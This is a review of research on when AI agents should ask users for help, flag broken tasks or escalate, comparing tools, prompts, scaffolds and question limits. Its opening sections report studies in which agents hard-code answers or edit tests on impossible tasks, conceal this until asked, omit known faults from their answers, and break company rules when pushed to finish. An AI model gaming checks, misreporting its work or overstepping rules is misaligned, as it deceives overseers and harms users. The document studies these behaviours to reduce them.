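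Two later studies reuse ImpossibleBench's tasks but don't compare agents with and without a way to flag them. In *Truthgate*, Ghosh (2026) tested newer Claude models on the benchmark's programming puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 21.7% of the impossible puzzles, Opus 5.5 on 2.8% and Haiku 5.5 on 1.7%. In all 55 cases of cheating in the main analysis, the agent admitted what it had done when Ghosh asked for a final report. Sonnet and Opus hadn't volunteered this in any of their 52 cases before being asked.

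*The Troy Moment* (Zhang, 2026) tested agents on seven tasks with contradictory tests and gave them an option to escalate in every run. In the 46 runs where nothing suggested that editing the tests might be acceptable, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.8 Flash never edited them. But they didn't always report the contradiction. Sol escalated in two of its 16 runs, and Fable escalated in either all of its runs or none, depending on the wording of the instructions. The sample is tiny, but it shows that an agent can respect a limit without telling anyone that the task is broken.

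### Separating the tool from the rules

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a reporting tool and an anti-cheating policy, separately and together, on nine programming problems with faulty checkers or test data. An agent can write a correct program and still fail these tests. In one problem, for example, several answers are valid but the checker accepts only one.

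The reporting tool takes the type of problem, the agent's assessment, the approaches it tried and a recommendation for the reviewer. The policy is a document that defines cheating and prohibits it. Eight models attempted each problem five times under each of four conditions. Gomez counted a run as cheating if the agent hard-coded an answer or changed the tests:

| | No policy | Policy |
|---|---|---|
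| No reporting tool | 23.6% | 9.7% |
| Reporting tool | 15.0% | 5.3% |

The reporting tool reduced cheating, but the policy reduced it more, and cheating was lowest with both. When agents had both, only two of the eight models still cheated, both of them Gemini models. Agents solved about as many problems as before, so they don't seem to have used the reports as an excuse to give up.

Even this design doesn't fully isolate the tool's effect, because the prompt that introduced the tool told agents that reporting is "always preferable to gaming the tests", which is itself a rule against cheating. A short instruction not to cheat, without a tool or a policy document, lowered the rate to 16.9%, close to the tool's 15.0%. Ghosh also found that one added sentence telling Sonnet 5.5 not to write special cases for the tests reduced its cheating from 22 of 60 puzzles to one. The policy in Gomez's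 study allowed agents to leave a task unfinished if they could complete it only by cheating, so it gave them a way to stop as well as a rule.

With the tool alone, agents filed reports in 59 of 360 runs, while the number of runs with cheating fell by 31, from 85 to 54. Many of the reports therefore probably came from agents that wouldn't have cheated anyway. The reports were still useful, because 153 of the 154 filed in the two conditions with the tool correctly identified the fault in the checker or its data. They also revealed the fault in 73 runs where reviewing the agent's visible reasoning and code comments had not.

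Agents often noticed a fault without mentioning it in their answers. Across the study, that review found a concern about the tests in 44% of runs, but agents raised one in their submitted answer in only 12%. The nine problems all come from one benchmark and differ widely in how much cheating they provoke, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere.

### Scaffolds that push agents to finish

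Instructions to keep working can also discourage an agent from using a reporting tool. *Unfinished-Bench* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 open models on office tasks that an agent could finish only by breaking a rule. In one task, the agent had to make payments, one of which lacked a required signature. The agents could not contact the person who could sign, so the only acceptable outcome was to do the permitted part, stop and report.

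Without encouragement to continue, agents broke rules written in company documents in 32.2% of runs. This rose to 43.6% when the researchers told agents at the start to finish the job and sent them back to work up to six times if they stopped early. Half of the additional violations, counting rules from the user as well as from documents, came before the scaffold had sent the agent back at all, so the opening instructions alone probably had a considerable effect.

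The agents usually knew the rule they broke. In 98.3% of the cases under pressure, the text of the rule had appeared in the agent's tool results before it first used one of the company's work tools. In a sample of these cases, the agent had written the rule down in its reasoning 89% of the time. Similarly, the coding agents in ImpasseBench usually had the evidence they needed but didn't act on it.

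*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (2026) found a larger effect in three open models. The violation rate rose from 38.9% to 68.8% when the scaffold pushed agents to continue. The rate stayed near 68.8% with three kinds of user who didn't question the agent, but fell back to about 38.9% with a user who did.

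## Does it matter where the action sits and how it is described?

Suppose the retailer's developers want their coding agent to ask about the missing fallback price instead of guessing. They could let it use the question tool while it writes code as well as while it plans. They could add their own question tool to the one that comes with the scaffold. They could also rewrite what the agent reads about asking, or have a second agent watch the first and decide when to ask. All of these change where the escalation action sits, but they work in different ways, and most experiments have changed several at once.

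### Four coding agents, before and after customisation

In *HiL-Dynamics* (May 2026), Trinh and colleagues ran HiL-Bench tasks in four scaffolds, each with a different model: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.7, Codex with GPT-5.5, Antigravity with Gemini 3.1 Pro, and OpenCode with GLM-5.1. Each task has at least three blockers that a simulated person can resolve.

With default prompts, Codex solved 7% of the tasks in at least one of three attempts, and Claude Code solved 3%. The agents made little use of their built-in question tools. Codex averaged 0.5 questions per attempt. If each question resolves at most one blocker, as in the original benchmark, Codex asked the three questions it needed in at most one in six attempts.

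The team then gave every agent a skill file, a document with instructions on when and how to ask for help. They also strengthened the guidance in the system prompt and gave the three agents with built-in question tools a second tool, `ask_human`. All the agents asked much more often and solved more tasks. Codex's best result was 53%, while Claude Code's was only 15%.

The agents used `ask_human` more effectively than their built-in tools. The team had expected this because they thought that any training or prompting that discouraged agents from using the old tool wouldn't affect a new one. That is plausible, since some scaffolds discourage or prevent questions once the agent starts implementing. But the team added new instructions along with the new tool, so the tool's own effect is unknown. OpenCode's results suggest that a tool alone may not be enough, since the researchers had given it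 a question tool from the start and it still asked very little with default instructions.

All four models had also attempted HiL-Bench in SWE-agent, the scaffold from the original study, whose prompt told them to use `ask_human`. For GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, the pass@3 results show how much the set-up matters:

| Model | Company's own scaffold, default | Company's own scaffold, best customisation | SWE-agent |
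|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 53% | 29% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3% | 15% | 27% |

The runs may not have used exactly the same tasks, but that is unlikely to explain such large gaps. GPT-5.5 did best in a customised Codex. Opus 4.7 did better in SWE-agent than in any tested version of Claude Code.

The scaffold also changed how GPT-5.5 worked. It tended to ask early in SWE-agent, while in Codex it explored the code first. The tuned instructions made it ask more without changing that order. Its failures also differed. It did far less checking in SWE-agent, and it often submitted work despite visible errors in Codex.

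Each product in *HiL-Dynamics* ran with a different model, so differences in the results could come from the product or the model. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) separates the two by averaging results from six models in each of three scaffolds. It compares each run with a list of things the agent should establish before coding. Agents in Claude Code covered 80% of the points about where to make a change, compared with 66% in Codex and 44% in OpenCode. For constraints and testing, the figures were 42%, 37% and 25%. The benchmark doesn't count how often agents ask a person questions, but an agent that hasn't worked out a task's constraints is less likely to notice that one is missing.

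### One instruction, opposite responses

Trinh and colleagues also varied the wording. Their starting instruction let an agent skip a question if it believed it could find the answer in the codebase. An agent working on the price importer might see that an older script stores zero for unreadable prices and decide it doesn't need to ask. In a stricter version, they told the agent that "even implicit answers from the codebase are not good enough".

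The stricter rule raised Claude Code's pass@3 by 22%. This must be a relative increase, probably from about 12% to 15%, since Claude Code's best result was 15%. Codex did not improve, because it was already asking about as often as it would.

Another version combined the strict rule with the words "MUST ask" and a warning that the agent would fail the task if it didn't. Codex went from 7.3% with its default set-up to 53.3%, and from 0.5 to 4.7 questions per attempt. Claude Code asked only 0.9 more questions per attempt and reached 12%, so the extra pressure gave it no advantage over the strict rule alone. (If the runs covered 150 tasks, which would fit the reported percentages, the difference between 12% and 15% is four or five tasks and could easily be chance.)

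Trinh and colleagues conclude that Codex responds to orders, while Claude Code depends more on whether it has permission to infer. The conclusion about Claude Code rests on small differences. The conclusion about Codex probably overstates the effect of the words "MUST ask", because the comparison starts from the default Codex, without the skill file or the added tool. If Codex was already asking near its maximum under the milder instruction, much of the rise must have come from adding the skill file and the tool.

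Neither instruction is safe to copy unchanged into a product. In HiL-Bench, specialists made sure the codebase didn't contain the answers, so a ban on inferring them could only help. In an ordinary repository, the older script's convention is often correct, and an agent that has to ignore it will ask people about things they have already decided.

In *Ambig-SWE*, Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025) tested different wordings on both complete and incomplete tasks, so they could see when agents asked needless questions. They had GPT-4o shorten issues from SWE-bench Verified, removing details such as error messages and code. Each agent, running in OpenHands, received either the original or the shortened issue, with one of three instructions. The neutral instruction told the agent that it could ask if anything was unclear. The moderate one told it to check that it had all the necessary information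 before proceeding, and the strong one told it that asking was critical to success.

The table shows how often each model asked about incomplete issues, followed by how often it asked about complete ones. A good result is a high first number and a low second one.

| Model | Neutral | Moderate | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 56% / 8% | 58% / 10% | 82% / 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 19% / 0% | 91% / 24% | 90% / 36% |
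| Claude Haiku 3.5 | 3% / 0% | 10% / 2% | 34% / 6% |
| Deepseek-v2 | 69% / 30% | 17% / 8% | 6% / 4% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 43% / 46% | 91% / 95% | 94% / 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder 480B | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

Strong wording made Claude Sonnet 4 more likely to ask and more selective about when it asked. With Sonnet 3.5, it only led to more needless questions than the moderate wording did. Llama asked more when encouraged but was no better at telling incomplete issues from complete ones. Deepseek-v2 asked less as the encouragement grew stronger, which the researchers call counterintuitive.

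Qwen 3 Coder never asked a question when asking was optional, under any of the three wordings of the invitation. It was clearly able to write questions, because in a separate experiment where asking was compulsory, it asked roughly six per issue, more than any other model.

These are old models, and the experiment counted only questions from the first three turns, so it undercounts questions from agents that explore the code before asking. That could explain some of Qwen's zeros, but it wouldn't explain why the same sentence had opposite effects on Sonnet 4 and Deepseek-v2.

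### Instructions that sit outside the system prompt

Developers who want an agent to ask for help more often usually start with the system prompt, but tool definitions can take up much more of what the agent reads. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) examined the complete requests that coding agents send to their models. Tool definitions took up 77% of the request in Claude Code, 72% in Qwen Code and 63% in OpenCode. In Claude Code, the system prompt took up 13%.

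Much of that text is about when to use a tool. The description of Claude Code's Workflow tool is 19,290 characters long, about twice the length of the whole system prompt, and it restricts the tool to cases where the user has explicitly asked for several agents to work together. If a question tool had a similar restriction, it would conflict with a system prompt line such as "ask when unsure", and a developer who looked only at the system prompt wouldn't see the conflict.

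This may partly explain why an added tool can do better than a built-in one, since the added tool's author also writes its description. It also suggests that, where the scaffold allows it, changing the existing tool's description would be an easier experiment than adding a new tool.

An instruction to ask for help can also come too early to be useful. By the time the importer's agent discovers that the fallback value is missing, it may have read thousands of lines of code since that instruction. Chen and colleagues' monitor for blocked coding agents avoids this by putting a reminder directly after the tool result that reveals the problem. Agents asked for help far more often with the monitor.

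### Does planning first help?

Pu and colleagues compared four ways of prompting GPT-5.2 on the office tasks in LHAW. CodeAct, their baseline, acts by writing and running code. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, Reflexion acts and then assesses its own work, and Plan & Execute writes an explicit plan before carrying it out. Each agent attempted 85 tasks that had information missing, including 15 "benign" ones that agents could complete without that information.

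| Strategy | Ask rate, all tasks | Questions per run, all tasks | Ask rate, benign tasks | Pass@3 with the question tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeAct | 73% | 1.3 | 58% | 40.3% |
| ReAct | 69% | 1.3 | 61% | 38.5% |
| Reflexion | 68% | 1.4 | 55% | 40.0% |
| Plan & Execute | 80% | 2.0 | 88% | 37.3% |

Plan & Execute asked the most, but it asked more often on benign tasks (88% of runs) than on tasks that were impossible without the missing information (77%). An agent that was finding the important gaps should ask more often on the impossible tasks. Pu and colleagues suggest that planning exposes more uncertainty, but writing a plan may simply produce a list of decisions, each of which looks like something to check with the user.

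The additional questions didn't lead to more solved tasks overall. On the 40 tasks that agents couldn't complete without the missing information, Plan & Execute with the question tool solved 18.4%, and the other three solved between 17.5% and 17.9%.

The difference in ask rates is also less reliable than it looks. The paper's main results give the baseline agent an ask rate of 87% on the same set of tasks, compared with 73% here. That 14-point gap between two measurements of the same configuration is larger than the gap between Plan & Execute and the baseline. The difference in the number of questions is larger, at about 50%, and more credible.

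All four agents could ask at any point, so the experiment tests the habit of planning and provides little evidence about scaffolds that allow questions only during planning. HiL-Bench provides better evidence about those scaffolds, because it found that Claude Opus 4.6 asked about far fewer blockers when it couldn't open the database. An agent that can read files and run queries while planning should ask about more of them, but it would still miss conflicts that appear only when it runs its own code.

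### A second agent that decides when to ask

An agent fixing a bug also has to notice when it is missing information. *Ask or Assume?* (Edwards and Schuster, 2026) splits these jobs between two agents. The main agent explores the repository and edits the code. The intent agent follows the record of the run, looks for signs of missing information, and decides when to raise this with the user.

The design was tested in OpenHands on a version of SWE-bench Verified with details removed from the issues. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pair of agents solved 69.4% of the issues, while a single agent that could also ask solved 61.2%. According to *When Coding Agents Should Ask Instead of Guess* (2026), which describes the June revision of the study, Sonnet solved 54.8% with no way to ask and 70.4% with the complete issues. With the intent agent, Sonnet therefore solved nearly as many issues as it did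 when no details were missing.

The pair asked questions on 68.8% of the 500 issues, with an average of three questions on each of those. It solved 120 of the 156 issues where it didn't ask, so it mostly stayed silent when it didn't need help. The agent with no way to ask solved 121 of the same 156. The whole gain therefore came from the issues the pair asked about, where the success rate rose from about 44% to 66%.

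Kimi K2.6 reached the same 69.4% with this design but asked about 87% of the issues, at almost nine questions each, which a user would find far more tiring. Splitting the work raised both models' scores by about eight points over a single agent, but the models still differed in when they asked.

The two designs also differed in when they asked questions. When Sonnet worked as a single agent, 44% of its questions came in the late stages of a run, when it might already have built a lot on a guess. With the intent agent, 42% came early and 43% in the middle. Asking earlier may account for some of the improvement. The intent agent also adds model calls and its own instructions, so dividing the work may not explain the whole gain.

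*CONTRA* independently tests the design on self-contained programming tasks with four other models, and reports a much smaller benefit. F1, which combines question precision and recall in the same way as Ask-F1, averaged 27.3% with an intent agent and 25.3% with only instructions to ask or write code. With the intent agent, recall rose from 19.3% to 23.6%, but precision fell from 41.6% to 33.0%.

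The average combines very different results across models. Grok 4.5 gained six points of F1, while GPT-5-mini and Gemini 3.1 Pro gained less than half a point. With GPT-5.5, recall rose five points but precision fell from 59% to 34%. The intent agent also had no repository to learn from and no long run to follow, and a second agent may be most useful in tasks that have them. The test also included complete tasks, where every question counts as a mistake, whereas Edwards and Schuster removed details from every issue.

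*CONTRA*'s own method relies less on a model's opinion of its own uncertainty. It generates a broad list of questions and drops those that are irrelevant or that the instructions already answer. For each remaining question, it takes two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. It keeps the question only if the two groups of programs consistently produce different results on at least one input.

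For the price importer, the programs that store zero and the programs that keep yesterday's price would give different results on any test file with an unreadable price, so the method would keep that question but drop one about what to call a variable. The method reached an average F1 of 41.2%, with higher precision and recall than the intent agent. It has to write six programs for every question it checks this way, which is reasonable for a short function but would take a lot of computation for a change across a large codebase.

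Other designs move the decision to ask elsewhere. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026), a separate clarifier model reads the conversation and replies "no", or "yes" followed by a single question. Its instructions forbid questions about anything the agent could look up with its tools. *Harness Engineering in LLM Tool Use via Agent-Native Reusable Tool Primitives* (2026) gives the decision to a planner, which keeps questioning the user until it judges it has enough information to write a full sequence of tool calls.

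The agent that can ask for help or report a blocker needs to see the evidence of the problem. Claude Code's main agent can question the user but may never receive word of a gap that a subagent found. An intent agent that follows the run avoids this if the record includes what the main agent read and not just its summaries.

### Testing a change before relying on it

A developer has to test the model, scaffold and instructions together, since an instruction that helps one combination can do nothing for another or make it worse. To check whether an added tool is worth having, the retailer's developers could run four versions of their agent on the same tasks, pairing the built-in tool and the added tool with both the old and the new instructions. If the agent does just as well with the built-in tool and the new instructions, they can leave out the added tool. *HiL-Dynamics* didn't isolate the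 tool's effect in this way.

The test also needs tasks where nothing is missing. Without them, Llama 3.1 would look better than Claude Sonnet 4 when strongly encouraged to ask, even though Llama asked almost as often when nothing was missing as when something was.

The developers would have to repeat the comparison after changing models. The moderate instruction worked best for Claude Sonnet 3.5, but Sonnet 4 missed 42% of the incomplete issues with it. With the strong wording, which had made Sonnet 3.5 ask too much, Sonnet 4 missed 18%.

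## How does the cost of asking change what agents do?

An instruction such as "MUST ask" makes an agent ask whether or not the question is worth asking. Each question takes somebody's time and attention, and the work may stop until the reply arrives. Whether asking is worthwhile depends on how likely the agent is to guess right and how much a wrong guess would matter.

### When is a question worth asking?

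An agent should ask when the expected gain from the answer is greater than the cost of the interruption and delay. Decision theorists call this gain the value of information: the expected improvement in the outcome from getting an answer before acting. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply the idea to language-model agents. They start with the value of acting now:

V(b) = the highest total, over all actions *a*, of Σ b(θ) × U(θ, a)

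Here θ is one of the things the user might want, b(θ) is the probability the agent gives it, and U(θ, a) is how good action *a* would be if the user did want it. The value of asking a question *q* is then:

VoI(q) = Σ p(y) × V(b after y) − V(b)

In this formula, y is a possible answer, p(y) is its probability, and "b after y" stands for the agent's beliefs after it gets that answer. If asking a question costs *c*, the agent picks the question with the highest VoI(q) − *c*. If no question scores above zero, it acts without asking.

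Suppose the retailer's price importer can fall back only on yesterday's price or zero, and the agent is 80% sure that the retailer wants yesterday's price. The right choice earns 100 points and the wrong one earns none. If the agent acts now, it can expect 80 points. If it asks someone who knows, it will get 100 whatever the answer is, so the value of information is 20 points. The other rows show what happens when one part of the example changes.

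| Case | Acting now | Asking first | Value of information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% sure, right choice worth 100 | 80 | 100 | 20 |
| 95% sure, right choice worth 100 | 95 | 100 | 5 |
| 80% sure, but it's a trial run and the right choice is worth 10 | 8 | 10 | 2 |
| 80% sure, right choice worth 100, but the person answers wrongly a quarter of the time | 80 | 80 | 0 |

If asking a question deducts 10 points, the agent should ask only in the first case. In the last case, hearing "zero" would raise the probability that the retailer wants zero from 20% to 43%, but yesterday's price would still be the better bet. The question is worthless in that case because no answer could change what the agent does.

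The agent is equally sure in the first and third cases, but the question is worth ten times as much in the first. A rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" gives the same answer in both cases. Dong and colleagues compared their method with confidence thresholds and other approaches on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choices and online shopping. Across different question costs, their method matched or beat the best-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

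The arithmetic is easy, but a real agent has to estimate the numbers. Dong and colleagues prompt the model for its probabilities and have it predict how a user would answer. To keep this manageable, they allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. An agent may also be able to search for the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) compares policies that differ in how much an agent searches before asking.

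### Models respond weakly to a stated price

*Language models seek help despite guaranteed score losses in question answering* (You, Jia and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models apply this rule on their own when the prompt gives the cost of asking. The study used seven open models of up to 32 billion parameters. For each of 2,291 multiple-choice questions, a model could answer alone or consult an expert whose accuracy the prompt stated. A correct answer earned one point whether it came from the model or the expert, but consulting the expert could carry a fixed fee and a waiting cost.

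The highest penalty for waiting was 1.5 points. At that level, a model that consulted the expert and got the right answer scored at most −0.5, while a model that answered alone and got it wrong scored zero. The models still consulted the expert in 21% to 94% of trials.

Introducing a small penalty for waiting often made models ask for help more. The researchers used each model's measured confidence in its own answers to calculate how often it should ask. When the penalty rose from zero to 0.1 points, help-seeking should have fallen by 10 to 16 percentage points, but in four models it rose by 12 to 14. Perhaps any mention of waiting draws the model's attention to the expert. Five of the seven models also asked more when told that the expert replies after zero seconds, with no points deducted.

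The models could nearly always identify the larger of two numbers. But when they had to use the accuracies and costs to work out which action had the higher expected score, they chose correctly only 59% to 69% of the time.

In another test, a simple rule outside the model compared the expected scores and chose between the model's answer and the expert's. The rule earned 0.18 to 0.27 more points per question than the models' own choices. It did just as well when it used a model's average accuracy instead of its confidence on each question, so the gain must have come mainly from applying the costs consistently.

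These were quiz questions, and most of the models were small, so agents on long tasks may behave differently. *Learning Steerable Clarification Policies with Collaborative Self-play* (2025) trained a model with 9 billion parameters to take numerical cost settings into account. Without such training, Gemini 2.5 asked more clarifying questions as the stated cost of asking went up.

### Telling an agent that the user is busy

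A system prompt can convey the cost of asking by describing the user, without giving a number. Pu and colleagues tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on LHAW's incomplete MCP-Atlas tasks, running 300 attempts with each of three user descriptions. The table shows how much the question tool raised the average checkpoint score, which gives credit for completing parts of a task. Without the tool, the score was 39.3%.

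| Description of the user | Questions | Gain in checkpoint score |
|---|---|---|
| Waiting in a live session to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |
| Working on other tasks but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Very busy with high-stakes tasks | 124 | 16.7 points |
| No description | 186 | 23.3 points |

Sonnet gained 0.13 points per question from the 124 questions it asked the busy user, about twice as much as from the extra questions it asked the other two users. With the available user, it asked 117 more questions than with the busy one and gained another 7.1 points, or 0.06 per extra question. With the waiting user, it asked another 25 questions and gained another 1.8 points, or 0.07 per extra question.

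These numbers look small because each is spread over 300 runs. One point on the average score equals three fully completed runs, so each of the 117 extra questions gained about 18% of a completed run. The available user should therefore welcome the extra questions unless the burden of answering one exceeds about 18% of the value of a completed task.

The smaller differences may be noise. Sonnet asked 55 fewer questions when the user wasn't described than when the user was described as available, but it gained almost as much.

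The descriptions also differed in more than the cost of asking. The one for the waiting user ended with "Do not guess." The one for the busy user told Sonnet to interrupt only if going ahead would lead to a factual failure, and to make reasonable assumptions about minor details. Sonnet may have been following these instructions without weighing the user's time. The quiz experiment, where the price changed but the instructions didn't, suggests that the instructions explain much of the difference in Sonnet's behavior, although that experiment used different models and much simpler tasks.

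How often Sonnet asked questions depended on both the task and the user. It used the tool 0.99 times per run when the user was waiting and the task was impossible without the missing information, but only 0.22 times per run when the user was busy and it could work out what was missing.

### A limit on the number of questions

A scaffold can limit how many questions it passes on instead of relying on the model's judgement. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) call this limit an interruption budget in *Ask Less, Ask Better*. They tested budgets of one, two and three questions per task with eight models in four areas of customer service: a shop, an airline, a phone company and online product search. The simulated customers started with a general request and gave details only when asked.

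The team also wanted a better measure of burden than the number of questions. A user may not mind deciding between a refund and a replacement but may resent confirming an order number that the agent could look up. They therefore gave each question a cost of one unit, plus up to one for being hard to read and up to one for being avoidable:

attention cost = Σ [1 + (1 − r/20) + (1 − v/10)]

A language model scored each question's readability *r* from 0 to 20 and its value *v* from 0 to 10. A question had high value only if the task needed the answer, the user could supply it, and the agent couldn't get it from the conversation or its tools. If the importer's agent asks a clear question about the fallback price and gets 18 for readability and 10 for value, the question's cost is 1.1 units. An equally clear question about where the price lists are stored, which the agent could find out by searching,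 might get 1 for value and have a cost of 2.0 units.

To check the measure, two people compared pairs of conversations that contained the same number of questions. When they judged one conversation more tiring, it was the one with the higher attention cost 75% of the time. Nearly all of this agreement came from avoidability, which alone matched their judgments 74% of the time. Reading effort alone matched 57%, which could be chance, though the paired conversations differed little in readability. The two people only read transcripts, so the study doesn't show how tired a customer would feel after answering the questions.

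The limits reduced attention cost far more than they reduced the reward, which is the benchmark's score for completing the task:

| Limit | Attention cost saved | Reward lost | Share of total reward kept | Share of the gain from asking kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 points | 86% | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 points | 92% | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 points | 94% | 80% |

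Measuring results as a share of total reward understates how much the question limits hurt performance. Agents with no limit averaged 49.4 points, while agents that couldn't ask any optional questions averaged about 35. Asking therefore added about 14 points, and agents limited to one question lost half of that gain.

Without a limit, questions beyond the third earned only 1.8 reward points per unit of attention, about half the average for all questions. By the value-of-information rule, a three-question limit therefore suits users who would give up about two points or more to save one unit of attention. Unlimited asking is better for users who mind questions less than that.

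Because the limit applied to messages, agents could also respond by putting more questions in each one. With a limit of one message, 64% of messages contained several questions, compared with 53% when there was no limit. In product search, a limit of three raised attention cost by 10%. A limit can't itself make an agent ask more, so the increase must have come from mentioning the limit in the prompt, which may have led some models to use up their allowance.

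Limiting questions reduced the demand on the user's attention less on research tasks, where the simulated user held between 2 and 20 clues and typically revealed one per question. Limits of one to eight questions reduced that demand by about 16% and lowered reward by 3.1 points. Zhang and colleagues count each unit of attention as equal to three points of reward, and by that measure unlimited asking was slightly better.

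### Alternatives to a fixed limit

Zhang and colleagues compared the limit with three other ways to control questions. The table shows averages for customer service on scales from 0 to 100. The rows with a limit average the results for one, two and three questions.

| Method | Task reward | Attention cost | Average value of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 49.4 | 29.5 | 63.5 |
| Prompt to ask sparingly | 47.0 | 24.9 | 65.7 |
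| Value-of-information gate | 47.4 | 30.7 | 58.6 |
| Limit | 44.7 | 13.7 | 69.4 |
| Limit plus review with memory | 43.9 | 12.0 | 71.7 |

Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced their use of human attention by 16% and lowered reward by 2.4 points. Limiting them to three questions saved more than twice as much attention and lowered reward only slightly more, by 2.8 points.

The value-of-information gate didn't save any attention. For each question, the model listed up to five interpretations of what the user wanted, gave each a probability, and predicted how the answer would change those probabilities. The gate approved the question if the model predicted that the leading interpretation's probability would rise by more than 0.27. The model overestimated these gains so much that 82% of its best questions passed. Among the approved questions, the predicted gain had no correlation with the value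 the judge gave them.

This gate also leaves out part of the formula that inspired it. It measures how much surer the agent will be but not how much harm a mistake would do, so it would treat the importer's trial run and the live shop the same way. Zhang and colleagues stress that their results apply to their own version of the method. In a further test with three GPT models, they combined the gate with the same limits on questions, and the combination earned 4.6 fewer points than the limit alone for the same demand on human attention.

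The review with memory worked better. Before the scaffold delivers a question, a second call to the same model checks it against an exact record of the user's earlier replies and a summary of what the agent has found with its tools. The reviewer can approve the question, replace it with a better one, or block it. The review lowered attention cost by a further 13%. It removed 20% of the questions with a value of 4 or less, but only 5% of those with a value of 8 or more. It added an average of 1.8 model calls and about eight seconds to each session.

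The reviewer needed its memory of the user's replies to filter questions well. Without it, the reviewer removed good and bad questions at similar rates and lowered reward for the same amount of user attention. In GPT-6 Astra's phone-company tasks, 36% of questions about the customer's phone line were repeats when the reviewer had no memory, 18% when that reviewer could see more of the recent conversation, and 1% when it had the full record of the user's replies.

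### Why more questions can lower success

Extra questions could be harmful even if the user didn't mind them, because each question and answer adds text the agent has to read, some of it possibly irrelevant. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* tested this by adding its clarifier model to an agent working on tau-bench's shop and airline tasks. With no clarifier, the agent succeeded on 15.4% of tasks. An untrained clarifier with 1.7 billion parameters asked 4.2 questions per task, and success fell slightly to 14.9%.

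The researchers then trained the clarifier with a reward based on information gain. Before and after each question, they measured how much probability the model gave to a written description of the user's true goal. A question earned a positive reward if the answer raised this probability and a negative one if it lowered it. Staying silent earned zero, so the clarifier was better off not asking than asking something useless. (Trinh and colleagues' training on HiL-Bench similarly penalised irrelevant questions.)

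The trained clarifier asked only 1.3 questions per task, and the agent's success rate rose to 17.8%, almost the 18% it achieved when it had the user's full instructions from the start. Much larger untrained models did about as well when used as clarifiers, but asked three to four times as many questions.

The team also varied the maximum number of questions in a setting that forced the agent to ask more. Average success rose from about 15% with no questions to over 21% with a moderate limit, then levelled off or fell at higher limits. The researchers attribute this to redundant exchanges that distract the agent, which is plausible, though the experiment doesn't isolate the cause.

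The evidence that questions hurt is fairly weak. The tests used only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so a difference of half a percentage point means very little. Some agents also benefited from an untrained clarifier, and DeepSeek-V3.2 improved from 33.3% to 39.6% with one. There is much stronger evidence that many questions are unnecessary, since the trained clarifier helped DeepSeek-V3.2 almost exactly as much while asking about a quarter as many questions.

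A success rate alone doesn't show how many unhelpful questions an agent asks. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) therefore also lowers a model's score for the text it writes and for questions that don't help. Llama 4 Scout and GPT-4.1 both worked out what the user meant in about 79% of conversations, but Llama took 2.1 turns on average and GPT-4.1 took 1.2. After these penalties, Llama scored 0.44 and GPT-4.1 scored 0.66.

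### Estimating the value of an answer

An agent that chooses questions by information gain can ask the wrong ones. The importer's agent could remove a lot of uncertainty by asking which of forty suppliers sends the unreadable prices, but if the same fallback applies to all of them, the answer wouldn't change the code. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method that avoids this problem by estimating how much an answer would improve the result.

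REVOIR first has a language model propose several things the user might want and score how well each fits the conversation. For each possibility, it simulates the answer to a question and chooses the best action given that answer. It also scores the best action it could take without asking. REVOIR asks only if asking scores higher after subtracting the cost of the question and the reply.

The researchers tested REVOIR on a simulated household assistant that prepares meals for users with unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. With example users in its prompt, REVOIR satisfied 59% of those users' preferences and 56% of new users' preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an assistant that always asked.

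Each question in this test carries a penalty of only 0.0005, on a scale where a perfect meal scores 1. REVOIR therefore asked little mainly because it expected most answers to make no difference. The test gives less evidence of how it would treat a user whose time is more valuable.

A separate test on ambiguous factual questions let the user correct wrong answers, so the agent could learn what the user wanted by trying something. With a model of 8 billion parameters, REVOIR asked fewer questions when corrections were possible, and the total number of questions and corrections also fell. Every other method asked more. For the importer, the agent could safely guess the fallback if the retailer will review the new prices before they go live, because a correction would take about as much effort as an answer. If the prices go live overnight, the agent should ask first.

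Extra reasoning alone didn't produce this behaviour. GPT-5.4 mini asked for very little clarification at reasoning efforts above "low", and its answers didn't consistently improve. The researchers suggest that it spent the extra effort on composing a better answer and little on deciding whether to ask.

REVOIR probably did better than Zhang and colleagues' gate partly because it scored the final result, while the gate scored only the agent's certainty. They were also tested on different tasks, so the results don't show which would work better in the same product. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. If the importer needs both a supplier's currency and its tax rate to calculate a price, each answer may seem useless on its own, so REVOIR may ask for neither.

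### What if the limit blocks the question that mattered?

A fixed limit on questions stays the same however much is at stake. Agents lost reward under Zhang and colleagues' limits, which shows that some of the blocked questions mattered. In product search, agents limited to one question kept 93% of the gain from asking, because they could ask about several preferences at once. In the other three areas, they kept only 20% to 35%.

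A strict limit on questions can do the most harm to an agent that asks well. On the phone-company tasks, GPT-6 Astra gained 12.8 points when the limit rose from one question to two, and another 5.9 when it rose to three. Without a limit, GPT-4.1 averaged 5.7 questions on the same tasks and gained only 5.5 points from asking. A shared limit strict enough to control GPT-4.1's wasteful questions would also restrict Astra's useful ones.

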